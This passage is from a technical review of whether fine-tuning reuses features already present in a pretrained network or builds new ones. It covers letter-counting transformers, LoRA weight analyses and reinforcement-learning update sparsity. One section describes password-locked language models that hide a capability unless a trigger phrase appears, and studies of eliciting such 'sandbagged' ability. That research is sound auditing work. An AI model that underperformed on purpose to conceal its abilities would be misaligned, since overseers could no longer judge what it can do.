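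In theory, about s + f + m log d noiseless examples are enough for fine-tuning to recover the correct coefficients, up to a constant factor in the number of examples. Here d is the number of candidate features, s is the number the task needs, f is the number of inherited features it does not need, and m is the number that are missing or have the wrong sign. With a million candidate features, log d is about 14, so a missing feature adds about 15 to the total, while a correctly inherited one adds 1. The penalty does nothing to remove irrelevant inherited features. With noisy data, some of them can remain in the fine-tuned network, so a feature that survives fine-tuning may not be useful for the new task.

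### From linear networks to large transformers

The same basic gradient calculation applies exactly in a transformer, where the gradient for a weight matrix combines the matrix's input activation with a signal from later layers. If a direction has a value but no readout, gradient descent first gives it a new readout, whatever the size of the model.

If GPT-2 Small is typical, though, strictly disconnected directions are rare in the residual stream, and fine-tuning will mostly strengthen weak readouts or stop one effect from cancelling another. In that case, the image classifiers with under-used bird features are a better model of recruitment than a readout that starts at exactly zero.

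The distortion theorem applies less directly to language models, because the damage it describes comes from a new output layer, and a language model normally keeps its pretrained output layer during fine-tuning. It is more relevant to reward models and classifiers that add a new output layer to a language model. The proof also uses a conserved quantity, and its conservation depends on plain gradient descent with small steps. Most large models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A weight with a consistently small gradient can then move about as fast as one with a large gradient, which makes any prediction about which features training will use first less reliable.

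The theories of feature reuse have the least support at scale. The experiments behind them used image classifiers and small transformers trained on modular (clock-style) addition. Even in these experiments, the convolutional network and the vision transformer needed different weight scales to show nested feature selection, and the theory does not predict which scale a given architecture needs. Nobody can yet use it to determine which regime a large language model is in.

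None of these theories covers reinforcement learning, which changes the error term. In supervised fine-tuning, every example supplies a target, even one that the base model would almost never produce, whereas in reinforcement learning the signal comes from outputs the model samples. If the base model never produces a behaviour, that behaviour is never rewarded, so training has no direct signal to grow a readout for it, however well the model represents what the behaviour requires.

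## Experiments on models built to contain a known ability

The theories of feature reuse assume we know which features a network held before fine-tuning, but nobody knows this for a language model trained on the web. If fine-tuning makes such a model good at a task, it may have brought out an ability from pretraining or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before fine-tuning. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a known ability into a model and then observing what fine-tuning does to it.

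### Teaching a letter-counter to count another letter

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built abilities into transformers in two ways. In the first, they wrote a short program that counts the a's in a string and used a tool called Tracr to compile it directly into the weights of a small transformer, without training. In the second, they trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. Each string began with tokens naming a task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count b's.

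Jain and colleagues varied how useful the old ability was for the new task. In some or all of the grammar strings used for fine-tuning, b occurred exactly one more time than a, so a model could get the number of b's by counting a and adding one. They call an ability weakly relevant if, like counting a here, it solves the fine-tuning examples but fails on others. They also varied how often the model was trained to count b during pretraining, since a model that can already count b has a strongly relevant ability.

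The table gives results for the grammar-trained models after 10,000 steps at the lowest learning rate, on strings where the shortcut fails.

| Share of pretraining counts that asked for b | Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Accuracy counting b | Accuracy counting a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 51.8% | 29.0% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 8.9% | 15.1% |
| 0.1% | All | 0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | None | 99.8% | 99.9% |
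| 30% | 80% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 30% | All | 73.9% | 97.6% |

In the third row, the model still counted b correctly 99.9% of the time on strings where the shortcut worked. It had evidently learned to count a and add one. More surprisingly, the model in the last row could count b almost perfectly before fine-tuning, and training on shortcut strings made it worse at counting b. A correct ability already in the model doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will use it.

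### What remained of the old ability

Jain and colleagues found that the model in the third row can still count a, although it appears to have lost that ability. They ranked neurons by how much removing each one should reduce the error on counting a, then deleted those at the top. In models fine-tuned at the low rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored accuracy on a and lowered accuracy on b. In a compiled model fine-tuned with the shortcut, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a by over 60 points. They call the small, local change that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper" around the old ability. The ranking uses correct answers to the old task, so the pruning is a little like training, but it is hard to see how deleting so few neurons could create the ability to count.

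Linear probes gave similar results. In most settings, they could recover the count of a from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the pretrained one. The exception was when fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and pretraining had included few examples that required counting b.

Jain and colleagues also introduced reverse fine-tuning, which retrains the fine-tuned model on its old task and measures how quickly the ability returns. If counting b had been common in pretraining, the model recovered its ability to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had been rare, recovery took about 3,000 steps. The control, a model that had learned to count b first and was now learning to count a, took 4,500 steps and also needed the higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so the quick recoveries are the better evidence.

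In one of their experiments, which needed neither probes nor retraining, pretraining used several different tokens to mean "count" and fine-tuning used only one of them. The fine-tuned model could no longer count a when given that token, but it still counted a perfectly when given the others, provided that counting b had been common enough in pretraining.

They repeated the test on a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop producing plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of its stories had a twist when the prompt asked for one, the same as for a control that had never seen stories with twists. Thirty steps of reverse fine-tuning raised this to 56%, compared with 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control reached 81% and the original model 75%. Earlier training on twists therefore made relearning faster but gave no lasting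 advantage on this measure.

These experiments show that abilities survive fine-tuning, without quite showing that fine-tuning recruits unused representations. The base model already used its count of *a*, and the shortcut reused that count for a second purpose.

A second compiled program comes closer to recruitment. It ranks all the letters in a string and outputs the fifth largest. The network represents the ranks of the other letters but uses them only to rule those letters out. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned this model to output the letter at a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, the model kept its sorting step, changed which position it read, and reached 91.1% accuracy. This matches the recruitment account, which predicts that the old representation stays in place and the change happens downstream of it.

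### When the learning rate is too large

The sorting model behaved differently at higher learning rates. These are its accuracies on the new task, without a shortcut in the fine-tuning data:

| Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.1% |
| 0.001 | 28.5% |
| 0.01 | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% |

Fine-tuning distorted the sorting step at every rate above the lowest. At the two middle rates, the model lost the old method without learning a good replacement. At the highest rate, the model presumably learned another method.

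The compiled counter followed a similar pattern. After fine-tuning on data without the shortcut at a learning rate of 0.01, it attended to both a and b, and a little retraining restored the old ability. After fine-tuning at 0.1, retraining at a low learning rate could not restore it. When the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut, the model kept attending to a even at the highest learning rate. Replacing the old computation therefore required both large updates and data that the old computation could not fit.

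We can infer little about ordinary language models from these particular learning rates, because compiled weights are unusually sparse and Jain and colleagues had to add noise to train them stably. They draw conclusions only about the usual practice of fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining.

### Changes inside the existing circuit

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found changes deeper in the network than the small addition near the output that the term "wrapper" suggests. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned them to refuse one of these tasks and keep doing the other.

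The effect of refusal training depended on the order of pretraining. Some models were trained on first-symbol and last-symbol copying equally often throughout, and those that learned both tasks used a shared attention layer for them. Disabling that layer cut accuracy to about 52% on one task and 43% on the other. Other models were trained mostly on last-symbol copying at first. Disabling the same layer in these models left accuracy at 2% on first-symbol copying and 99% on last-symbol copying, so the two tasks had largely separate circuits. Training a model to refuse one task caused much more refusal of the other in the models with a shared circuit.

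Activation patching showed that refusal depended on the same components that had mattered most for copying. Bruijns and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning co-opted the existing circuit rather than only changing the readout. The result is consistent with repurposing, but they patched whole components, which can carry old and new signals along different directions. A model also has to identify the task before it can refuse the right one, so refusal should depend partly on the old circuit even without repurposing.

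An existing circuit may also be less reusable than it looks. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that had learned to combine two facts, where the first leads to an intermediate entity and the second starts from it. They learned this through grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. After fine-tuning on new facts, the models could often use a new fact in the first step and complete the second step from old knowledge. When the second step needed a new fact, they found the right intermediate entity but failed to complete that step. Fixing this took another period of grokking or much more data.

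### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, applied the planting method to language models of about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password (by default, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked model without the password to see how much of its ability would return.

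For programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

Training on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also recovered some of the locked models' accuracy. They became more accurate than Llama 7B, so part of their accuracy can't have come from the examples. But they stayed below their accuracy with the password, no matter how many of these examples they were trained on. For critiques of faulty code, even training on good examples left the model well below its performance with the password, probably because it could not imitate them closely.

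Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and programming examples helped restore performance in mathematics, even when the two subjects had different passwords. In a control experiment, training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. That effect is too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training can recover some of the hidden ability.

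A locked ability behaves like the dormant unit in the three-unit network, and the password switches it on. Greenblatt and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so their results do not show which representations changed.

### Where recovery failed

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it any. This recovered most of the ability in programming and critiques. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model samples, so it did badly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one and almost never produced a correct solution. It also failed when the locked model had learned to emit random tokens, because there were no correct answers to reinforce.

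Later replications have had mixed results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, fully restored the performance of locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B by training on one correct demonstration of the task, but not by training on demonstrations of tasks on which the model was already doing its best. The gradient formulas may explain the second result, because when the model already answers an example well, the error is small and so is the update.

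Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, had less success with ordinary fine-tuning. They tested two password-locked Mistral models, one built on a raw pretrained model and one on an instruction-tuned model, and obtained these accuracies:

| Method | Built on a pretrained model | Built on an instruction-tuned model |
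|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on a few examples | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| LoRA on the same examples | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

The last method switches off the attention heads whose connections to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms, then trains a small correction to each. It used no more examples than the other training methods, so the ability was available and ordinary fine-tuning failed to bring it out. The test format may explain much of the difference from the one-example results. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice benchmarks, the format in which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples.

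If an ability returns after one or two examples, the model almost certainly had it, but the model may still have an ability that a few examples fail to bring back.

### How close to the surface is a planted ability?

The main worry about password-locking is that the lock may be much easier to remove than whatever keeps a natural ability from showing. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained a strong version of the model to do each task well, then trained the locked model to reproduce that performance when given the password. For multiple-choice questions, they used correct answers instead of a strong model's outputs. A model would have had no such training in an ability that it gained in pretraining but never expressed. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that natural hidden abilities may be less "salient", and Taylor and colleagues also warn that locked models may be unusually easy to unlock.

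Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this worry with 18-million-parameter transformers that applied sequences of simple functions to short lists of digits. Some models learned the functions first and were given the lock later through fine-tuning, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not very much. The way an ability was hidden therefore affects how easily it returns. But these models, too, used the ability throughout training whenever the password appeared, so the experiment does not cover an ability that the model never expressed.

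Donoway and colleagues offer a way to measure the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. Let ℓ be the number of bits the model needs to encode a correct answer, which is small when the model gives that answer a high probability. They define excess description length as

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L(θ*)

The sum adds up the model's loss on each of the n training answers just before it trains on that answer, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose there are 100 training examples and the finished model's loss is 0.1 bits per answer. If the loss starts at 2 bits per answer and drops to 0.1 after five examples, the excess is 9.5 bits. If it takes 60 examples to drop, the excess is 114 bits. A low excess suggests that the training data supplied little and the model already had most of what it needed.

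However, the measure depends on the training method, and a poor method could make a hidden ability look newly taught. Fine-tuning all weights might have done this for the locked Mistral models. The measure also tracks improvement in prediction, not changes in representations, so a low total would be consistent with either a new readout for a disconnected direction or a new trigger for a dormant one.

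### Do networks keep features they don't need?

Password-locked models contain a complete ability, from input to output. Recruitment in the stricter sense requires features that training left unused, and it is unclear whether networks keep many of them.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained each of their image classifiers to label only the shape, texture or colour in artificial pictures where all three varied independently. They then used linear probes to test what the upper layers encoded. Training made the labelled feature easier to decode and the other two harder, but probes for those two generally still scored above chance.

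Much of this leftover information had never been learned. In pictures of large letters made out of small ones, probes could identify either letter from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network with over 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 4.3%. So when a probe finds an unneeded feature in a trained network, that feature may come from the input and the architecture rather than from training. In some cases, training suppressed useful features. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, one network relied on colour, and shape became harder to decode than before training.

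A feature's difficulty also affected whether it could be decoded. A further experiment used strings of 32 binary digits as inputs. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which needs a nonlinear calculation. The easy feature remained decodable even when it was useless for the task, but the hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. This fits the stacked-picture experiment of Kirichenko and colleagues, where a new output layer could recover only the simpler kinds of ignored picture.

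In Jain and colleagues' models, however, the count of "a" often survived long after fine-tuning had stopped rewarding it, probably because small updates were not enough to remove it. Together with the result for the hard feature, this suggests that the complex features fine-tuning can recruit are mostly ones that some part of pretraining once required, and that a network is unlikely to contain many that were never useful. Predicting text from the whole web requires many features, so a language model probably has far more to recruit than an image classifier trained on one label. But most of those features would have been used on some pretraining text, even if they appear inactive on the inputs a researcher tests.

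## Comparing the weights before and after

Ordinary language models have no planted abilities to track, but a researcher with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other. For each weight matrix W, the difference ΔW is exactly how training changed it. It is much less clear from ΔW whether training used old features or built new ones.

### Singular vectors

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The singular value decomposition splits this operation into separate channels:

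W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Channel 1 measures how far the input extends along v₁, multiplies the result by σ₁, and adds that much of u₁ to the output. Each of the other channels does the same with its own v, σ and u. The input directions v are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions u. These directions are the singular vectors of W, and the multipliers σ are its singular values, listed from largest to smallest. The size of the matrix, ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

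Fine-tuning seems to recruit an existing representation when it amplifies a weak channel without changing the channel's directions, and to build a new one when it produces a strong channel unlike any in the pretrained weights. Researchers have reported both patterns for LoRA.

### What LoRA amplifies

In the original LoRA work, Hu and colleagues compared ΔW with W for one matrix in GPT-3, a raw pretrained model. The matrix sits in the 48th of 96 layers and computes attention queries, the vectors that help determine which tokens an attention head takes information from. They took the singular vectors of the LoRA update, with its output directions as the columns of U and its input directions as the rows of V, and calculated UᵀWVᵀ. The size of this product measures how strongly the pretrained matrix already connected those inputs to those outputs. The amplification factor compares the update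 with that existing connection:

‖ΔW‖ / ‖UᵀWVᵀ‖

| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Size of W along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Size of W along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Size of W along its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Amplification factor | 21.6 | 1.9 |

Hu and colleagues suggested that LoRA amplifies features that pretraining had learned but not emphasised. The large amplification factor at rank 4 does not show that the features already existed. A random update of the same size would have a factor of 6.91/0.02, or about 350, and an update along a connection that W lacks entirely would have an infinite one. The better evidence is that W is 16 times stronger along the update's directions than along random ones. But some overlap between W and the update is likely whatever the task, because pretraining built W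 from gradient steps of the form ghᵀ and fine-tuning on more text adds steps of the same form.

They took the drop to about 2 at rank 64 as a sign that the task needs only a few strongly amplified directions. But much of the drop comes from measuring more directions. GPT-3 is 12,288 numbers wide and the full matrix has size 61.95, so 4 random directions on each side capture about 61.95 × 4/12,288 = 0.02 of it, and 64 capture 0.32. The ratio's denominator would grow 16-fold by chance. Their accuracy results are a better argument for low rank. When they adapted the query and value matrices, rank 1 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5%.

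The main problem is that the factor describes only the weights, and a channel that looks unemphasised in the weights can still have a strong effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two channels with singular values 10 and 0.1. If activations typically extend 1 unit along the first input direction and 200 units along the second, the first channel contributes 10 to the output and the second contributes 20. A direction that the query matrix barely reads may also be read strongly by the key and value matrices or the MLP.

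Hu and colleagues did not probe these directions or erase them from GPT-3, so they could not tell whether any were unused. Their result is equally compatible with recruitment and with a new connection between features already in use.

### Intruder dimensions

If LoRA only turned up weak channels, the fine-tuned matrix would have the same singular vectors as before, in a different order. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that it often does not. Their test goes as follows:

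1. Compute the singular vectors of the matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare each one with every output direction of the pretrained matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
4. Count the direction as an intruder dimension if even its best match falls below a threshold ε.

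In symbols, a fine-tuned singular vector yⱼ is an intruder if maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε, where the xᵢ are the pretrained singular vectors.

They applied the test to LLaMA2-7B, a raw pretrained model that other researchers had fine-tuned on code or mathematics. LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, where a direction can resemble an old one fairly closely and still count as an intruder. LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics had no intruders either, so intruders seem to come from restricting the update to few directions.

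Shuttleworth and colleagues also linked intruders to forgetting, which they measured in most of these tests as the rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. In one set of runs on RoBERTa, a smaller model similar to BERT, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with that loss and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they then shrank the strongest one in each matrix. The table shows the results of cutting it to 30% of its size.

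| Model and task | LoRA rank | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | −8.3% | −14.5% |

Shrinking pretrained singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit of shrinking is specific to intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that the size of an intruder is not essential to the new task. Their conclusion fits the rank-256 result, but at ranks 1 and 16 the intruders evidently carry some of what the model learned.

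Despite their intruders, LoRA models trained on a single task usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, though, each task added its own intruders, and the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned ones.

### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived the point at which an intruder should appear. They start with an update that adds one connection of strength θ between a random input direction and a random output direction. For a square matrix with p singular values, a new leading singular value emerges when θ exceeds

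θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z₀ is slightly larger than the largest singular value. Rectangular matrices need a longer formula of the same kind. The strongest connection in a LoRA update has strength γσ₁(BA), where γ is LoRA's scaling constant. So the multiple of the trained update at which an intruder should appear is

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

If s* is below 1, the formula predicts an intruder in the adapter as trained.

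The threshold θ̄ depends on all the singular values. Suppose the largest is 10 and z₀ is 10.1. If all the others are close to 1, θ̄ is about 9.9, so the new connection must be nearly as strong as the strongest old one. If the singular values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, θ̄ is only 3.8. The same fine-tuning could therefore create intruders in one matrix and none in another.

To test this, Xie and Alanwar trained 18 LoRA adapters on seven models, including ordinary transformers, a mixture-of-experts model and Mamba, which has no attention. They scaled each adapter's update by 25 strengths and recorded the strength at which the first intruder appeared in each of 9,840 matrices. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of the matrices. Given one layer with an intruder in the trained adapter and one without, the prediction ranked the two correctly 89%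 of the time on average.

The 82% is less impressive than it sounds. Xie and Alanwar report that giving every layer in an adapter that adapter's median threshold gets 83%, although this requires measuring the thresholds first. The main version of the law also had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured thresholds, slightly worse than the 0.72 from using the largest singular value alone. A version that combines two ways of locating the top of the spectrum did much better, with 98% within a factor of two and a correlation of 0.83. They chose that combination after seeing these data. The most convincing result in the paper is that it also worked on six adapters that other people had trained, with 99.7% within a factor of two and a correlation of 0.90.

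The threshold also helps locate damage. Xie and Alanwar scaled up an adapter for Mistral-7B in only the layers above their thresholds, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) reached 9,340. When they added the same total update to the layers below their thresholds, perplexity reached 39. On two other models, the difference was only about 1.5-fold.

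### Does a new weight direction mean a new representation?

An intruder is new only relative to the individual singular vectors of the old matrix. In a square matrix of full rank, those vectors span the whole space, so every intruder is a mixture of them. An equal mixture of 16 old output singular vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with each, which is low enough to count as an intruder at most thresholds. A model's features need not line up with the singular vectors, so the mixture may be the direction of a feature the model already used before fine-tuning.

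Intruders can also appear without any learning. Xie and Alanwar added strong but meaningless connections between random directions to about 24 matrices, and every matrix gained an intruder at the predicted strength. When they instead concentrated the update along some of the weaker existing directions, a new leading singular value emerged but never counted as an intruder. The amplification account predicts this pattern, and the intruder test correctly separates it from a random mixture, though it cannot separate a random mixture from a meaningful one.

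The counts in trained models would also be hard to explain if each intruder were a new representation. At rank 256, with the same training recipe and mathematics data, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B contained intruders, while none in OLMo-2-7B did. Halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share to 27%, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. It is unlikely that Mistral needed new representations throughout the network for a task that OLMo learned without any, or that most of them became unnecessary at a lower learning rate.

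A model could also build new features without producing intruders. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the updates spread over roughly 350 to 385 directions per matrix, and the strongest new connection was typically less than 1% of the threshold. A new feature built from many such small changes would not show up in the leading singular vectors.

These results weaken both the case for new construction and the case for recruitment. A new connection could join an old feature to an old readout, copy an old feature to a new place, or detect something the base model never encoded. The weights alone are not enough to tell which, because that depends on what varies along the connection's input direction when the model runs.

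### Reinforcement learning and sparse updates

Reinforcement learning seems to change models less than supervised fine-tuning does, which might suggest that it mostly uses what the model already has. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes DPO and similar methods. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a raw pretrained model and trained for over 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights stayed within that limit. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

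Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start, one with DPO and one with an online method, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Compared with the full run, between 90 and 94% of all the weights ended up with the same values, and average accuracy was slightly higher. They attribute the sparsity of the updates mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce.

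However, an update that changes a small set of weights can still involve many directions. The changed weights were scattered over nearly every matrix, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. If an update changes a random fifth of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it changes the weights from about 819 inputs to each output. Such an update could depend on almost any direction in the activation space, so its sparsity does not identify a set of features that training recruited.

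The sparsity is also partly a rounding effect, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Path Not Taken*. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.01 can only move in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller changes disappear. The steps are much finer for a weight near 0.0001, but a change of nearly 10% would still fall within the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 and be counted as no change.

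Using a test suited to the weights' numerical format, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, but the tendency for the same weights to change across runs remained. They compared five models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one layer, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance.

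### Avoiding the strongest directions

Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each weight matrix from only its largest singular values and their vectors, and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. It barely altered the singular values or rotated the leading singular vectors, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both more. The same contrast appeared between two versions of Qwen3-14B that performed about equally well at mathematics, so differences in how much the models had learned don't fully explain it.

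Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so each step changes the output distribution only slightly. This limits the size of the weight change, and therefore how far the strongest singular vectors can turn. For the top k of them, the sine of the angle is at most

‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update. The bound is only useful when the gap between neighbouring singular values is larger than the update. Xie and Alanwar checked a similar condition for their LoRA adapters and found that it failed in all 9,840 matrices, because the gaps in real models are so small. Updates from reinforcement learning may be small enough to satisfy it, but for now the measurements are more persuasive than the proof.

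Zhu and colleagues tested the role of the pretrained weights by rotating them in two layers without changing the model's outputs. The weights that training then changed in those layers overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only at chance level, while overlap in other layers remained high. They take this as causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers training. But rotation mixes the weights together, so a given position in the matrix no longer stands for the same connection. Training might simply have made the same change to the model's computation through different entries.

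Later work examines what happens when training does alter the strongest directions. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, measured individual training steps in two instruction-tuned models. On average, 93.8% of an update's squared size in Qwen3-8B, and 97.7% in GLM4-9B, lay outside the leading directions on both the input and output sides. These percentages mean little without the number of leading directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a random update would have 99.6% of its squared size outside if there were 8 leading directions on each side, and 94% if there were 129. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the chance level before looking for unusual steps.

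In the runs shown, repeated spikes above chance in the update's overlap with the leading directions accompanied, and often preceded, a fall in accuracy. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers also directly edited the update at step 150 of a run in which Qwen3-8B was learning to use tools. They increased the overlapping part while keeping the update's total size fixed. Accuracy fell further the more they increased it, but adding the same amount in random directions did much less harm. Removing the overlapping part raised accuracy above the original 56.9%.

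They then trained models with every update confined to the space outside the top eight directions on each side. This beat the strongest competing method by 1.0 to 2.4 points on mathematics, programming and tool use. The likely reason is that the strongest directions already serve many purposes, so repurposing them for one task damages others. But weak directions may still be in use, so this result doesn't show that training outside the strongest directions draws on unused features.

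### Learning with 13 parameters

The most extreme result on small updates comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7.6 billion parameters (which they round to 8 billion), on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

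Here U, Σ and V contain the two strongest channels of the pretrained matrix, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many matrices share.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest this is because supervised training has to fit every detail of a written solution, including the many that don't affect whether the answer is right. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit per attempt.

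TinyLoRA's update can only reconnect the strongest input and output directions of each matrix, the directions that Zhu and colleagues found reinforcement learning avoids. Since TinyLoRA still learns, avoiding these directions is a tendency of ordinary training and not a requirement for learning. TinyLoRA cannot introduce any other directions, so it is an unusually clear case of learning with existing connections, though these are the strongest connections in the model and not neglected ones.

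The size of the improvement is uncertain because Morris and colleagues report two accuracies for the untrained model. They give 76% when they compare the two training methods, but a later table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Training 13 numbers added 15 points or about 3, depending on which figure is right. Their results on six mathematics tests, after training on harder problems, are more informative. The average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

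The argument for a pre-existing ability is that the thirteen trained numbers, stored in bfloat16, hold only 208 bits. That is far too little to store a method for solving mathematics problems, so nearly everything the model needs must come from the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge and training changed only its style, for example by making the answers longer. In support of this, Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems.

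The argument is weakest where it infers that the frozen weights contain the ability because they supply the rest. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze image networks at their random starting weights and trained only the scale and shift that a normalisation layer applies to each feature. The networks, which had learned nothing before that training, performed surprisingly well, partly by learning to switch off about a third of their random features. Evidently, a small number of adjustments to a large collection of arbitrary features can be enough to produce a new skill.

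The comparison is limited, because scaling and shifting every feature takes far more than 13 numbers, and recognising images is a different kind of task. Still, it shows that training only a few parameters doesn't prove the ability was already stored. A stored ability could also have been in use before training. Qwen already solved at least three quarters of the GSM8K problems by then, so whatever it used to solve them was affecting its outputs.

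The decisive control for the 13-parameter experiment would be a second model of the same design and size, pretrained on the same text with the mathematics removed. A random language model would not work as the control because it would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. Researchers would give both models the same 13 adjustable numbers and train them on problems that each sometimes solves, so that both receive rewards. If the model without mathematical pretraining improved as much as the other, the small update would not be evidence of a stored mathematical ability. A much smaller improvement would mean that general-purpose features are not enough to explain the result.

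## Comparing the activations before and after

The weights show which connections fine-tuning changed, but not which features those connections carry when the model runs. To find out, researchers feed the same text to a model before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations. In most of these studies, they first convert the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Whether fine-tuning seems to reuse old features or create new ones depends partly on which model's activations they used to train the SAE.

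### Applying the base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model

A common type, the TopK SAE, rewrites an activation x in two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

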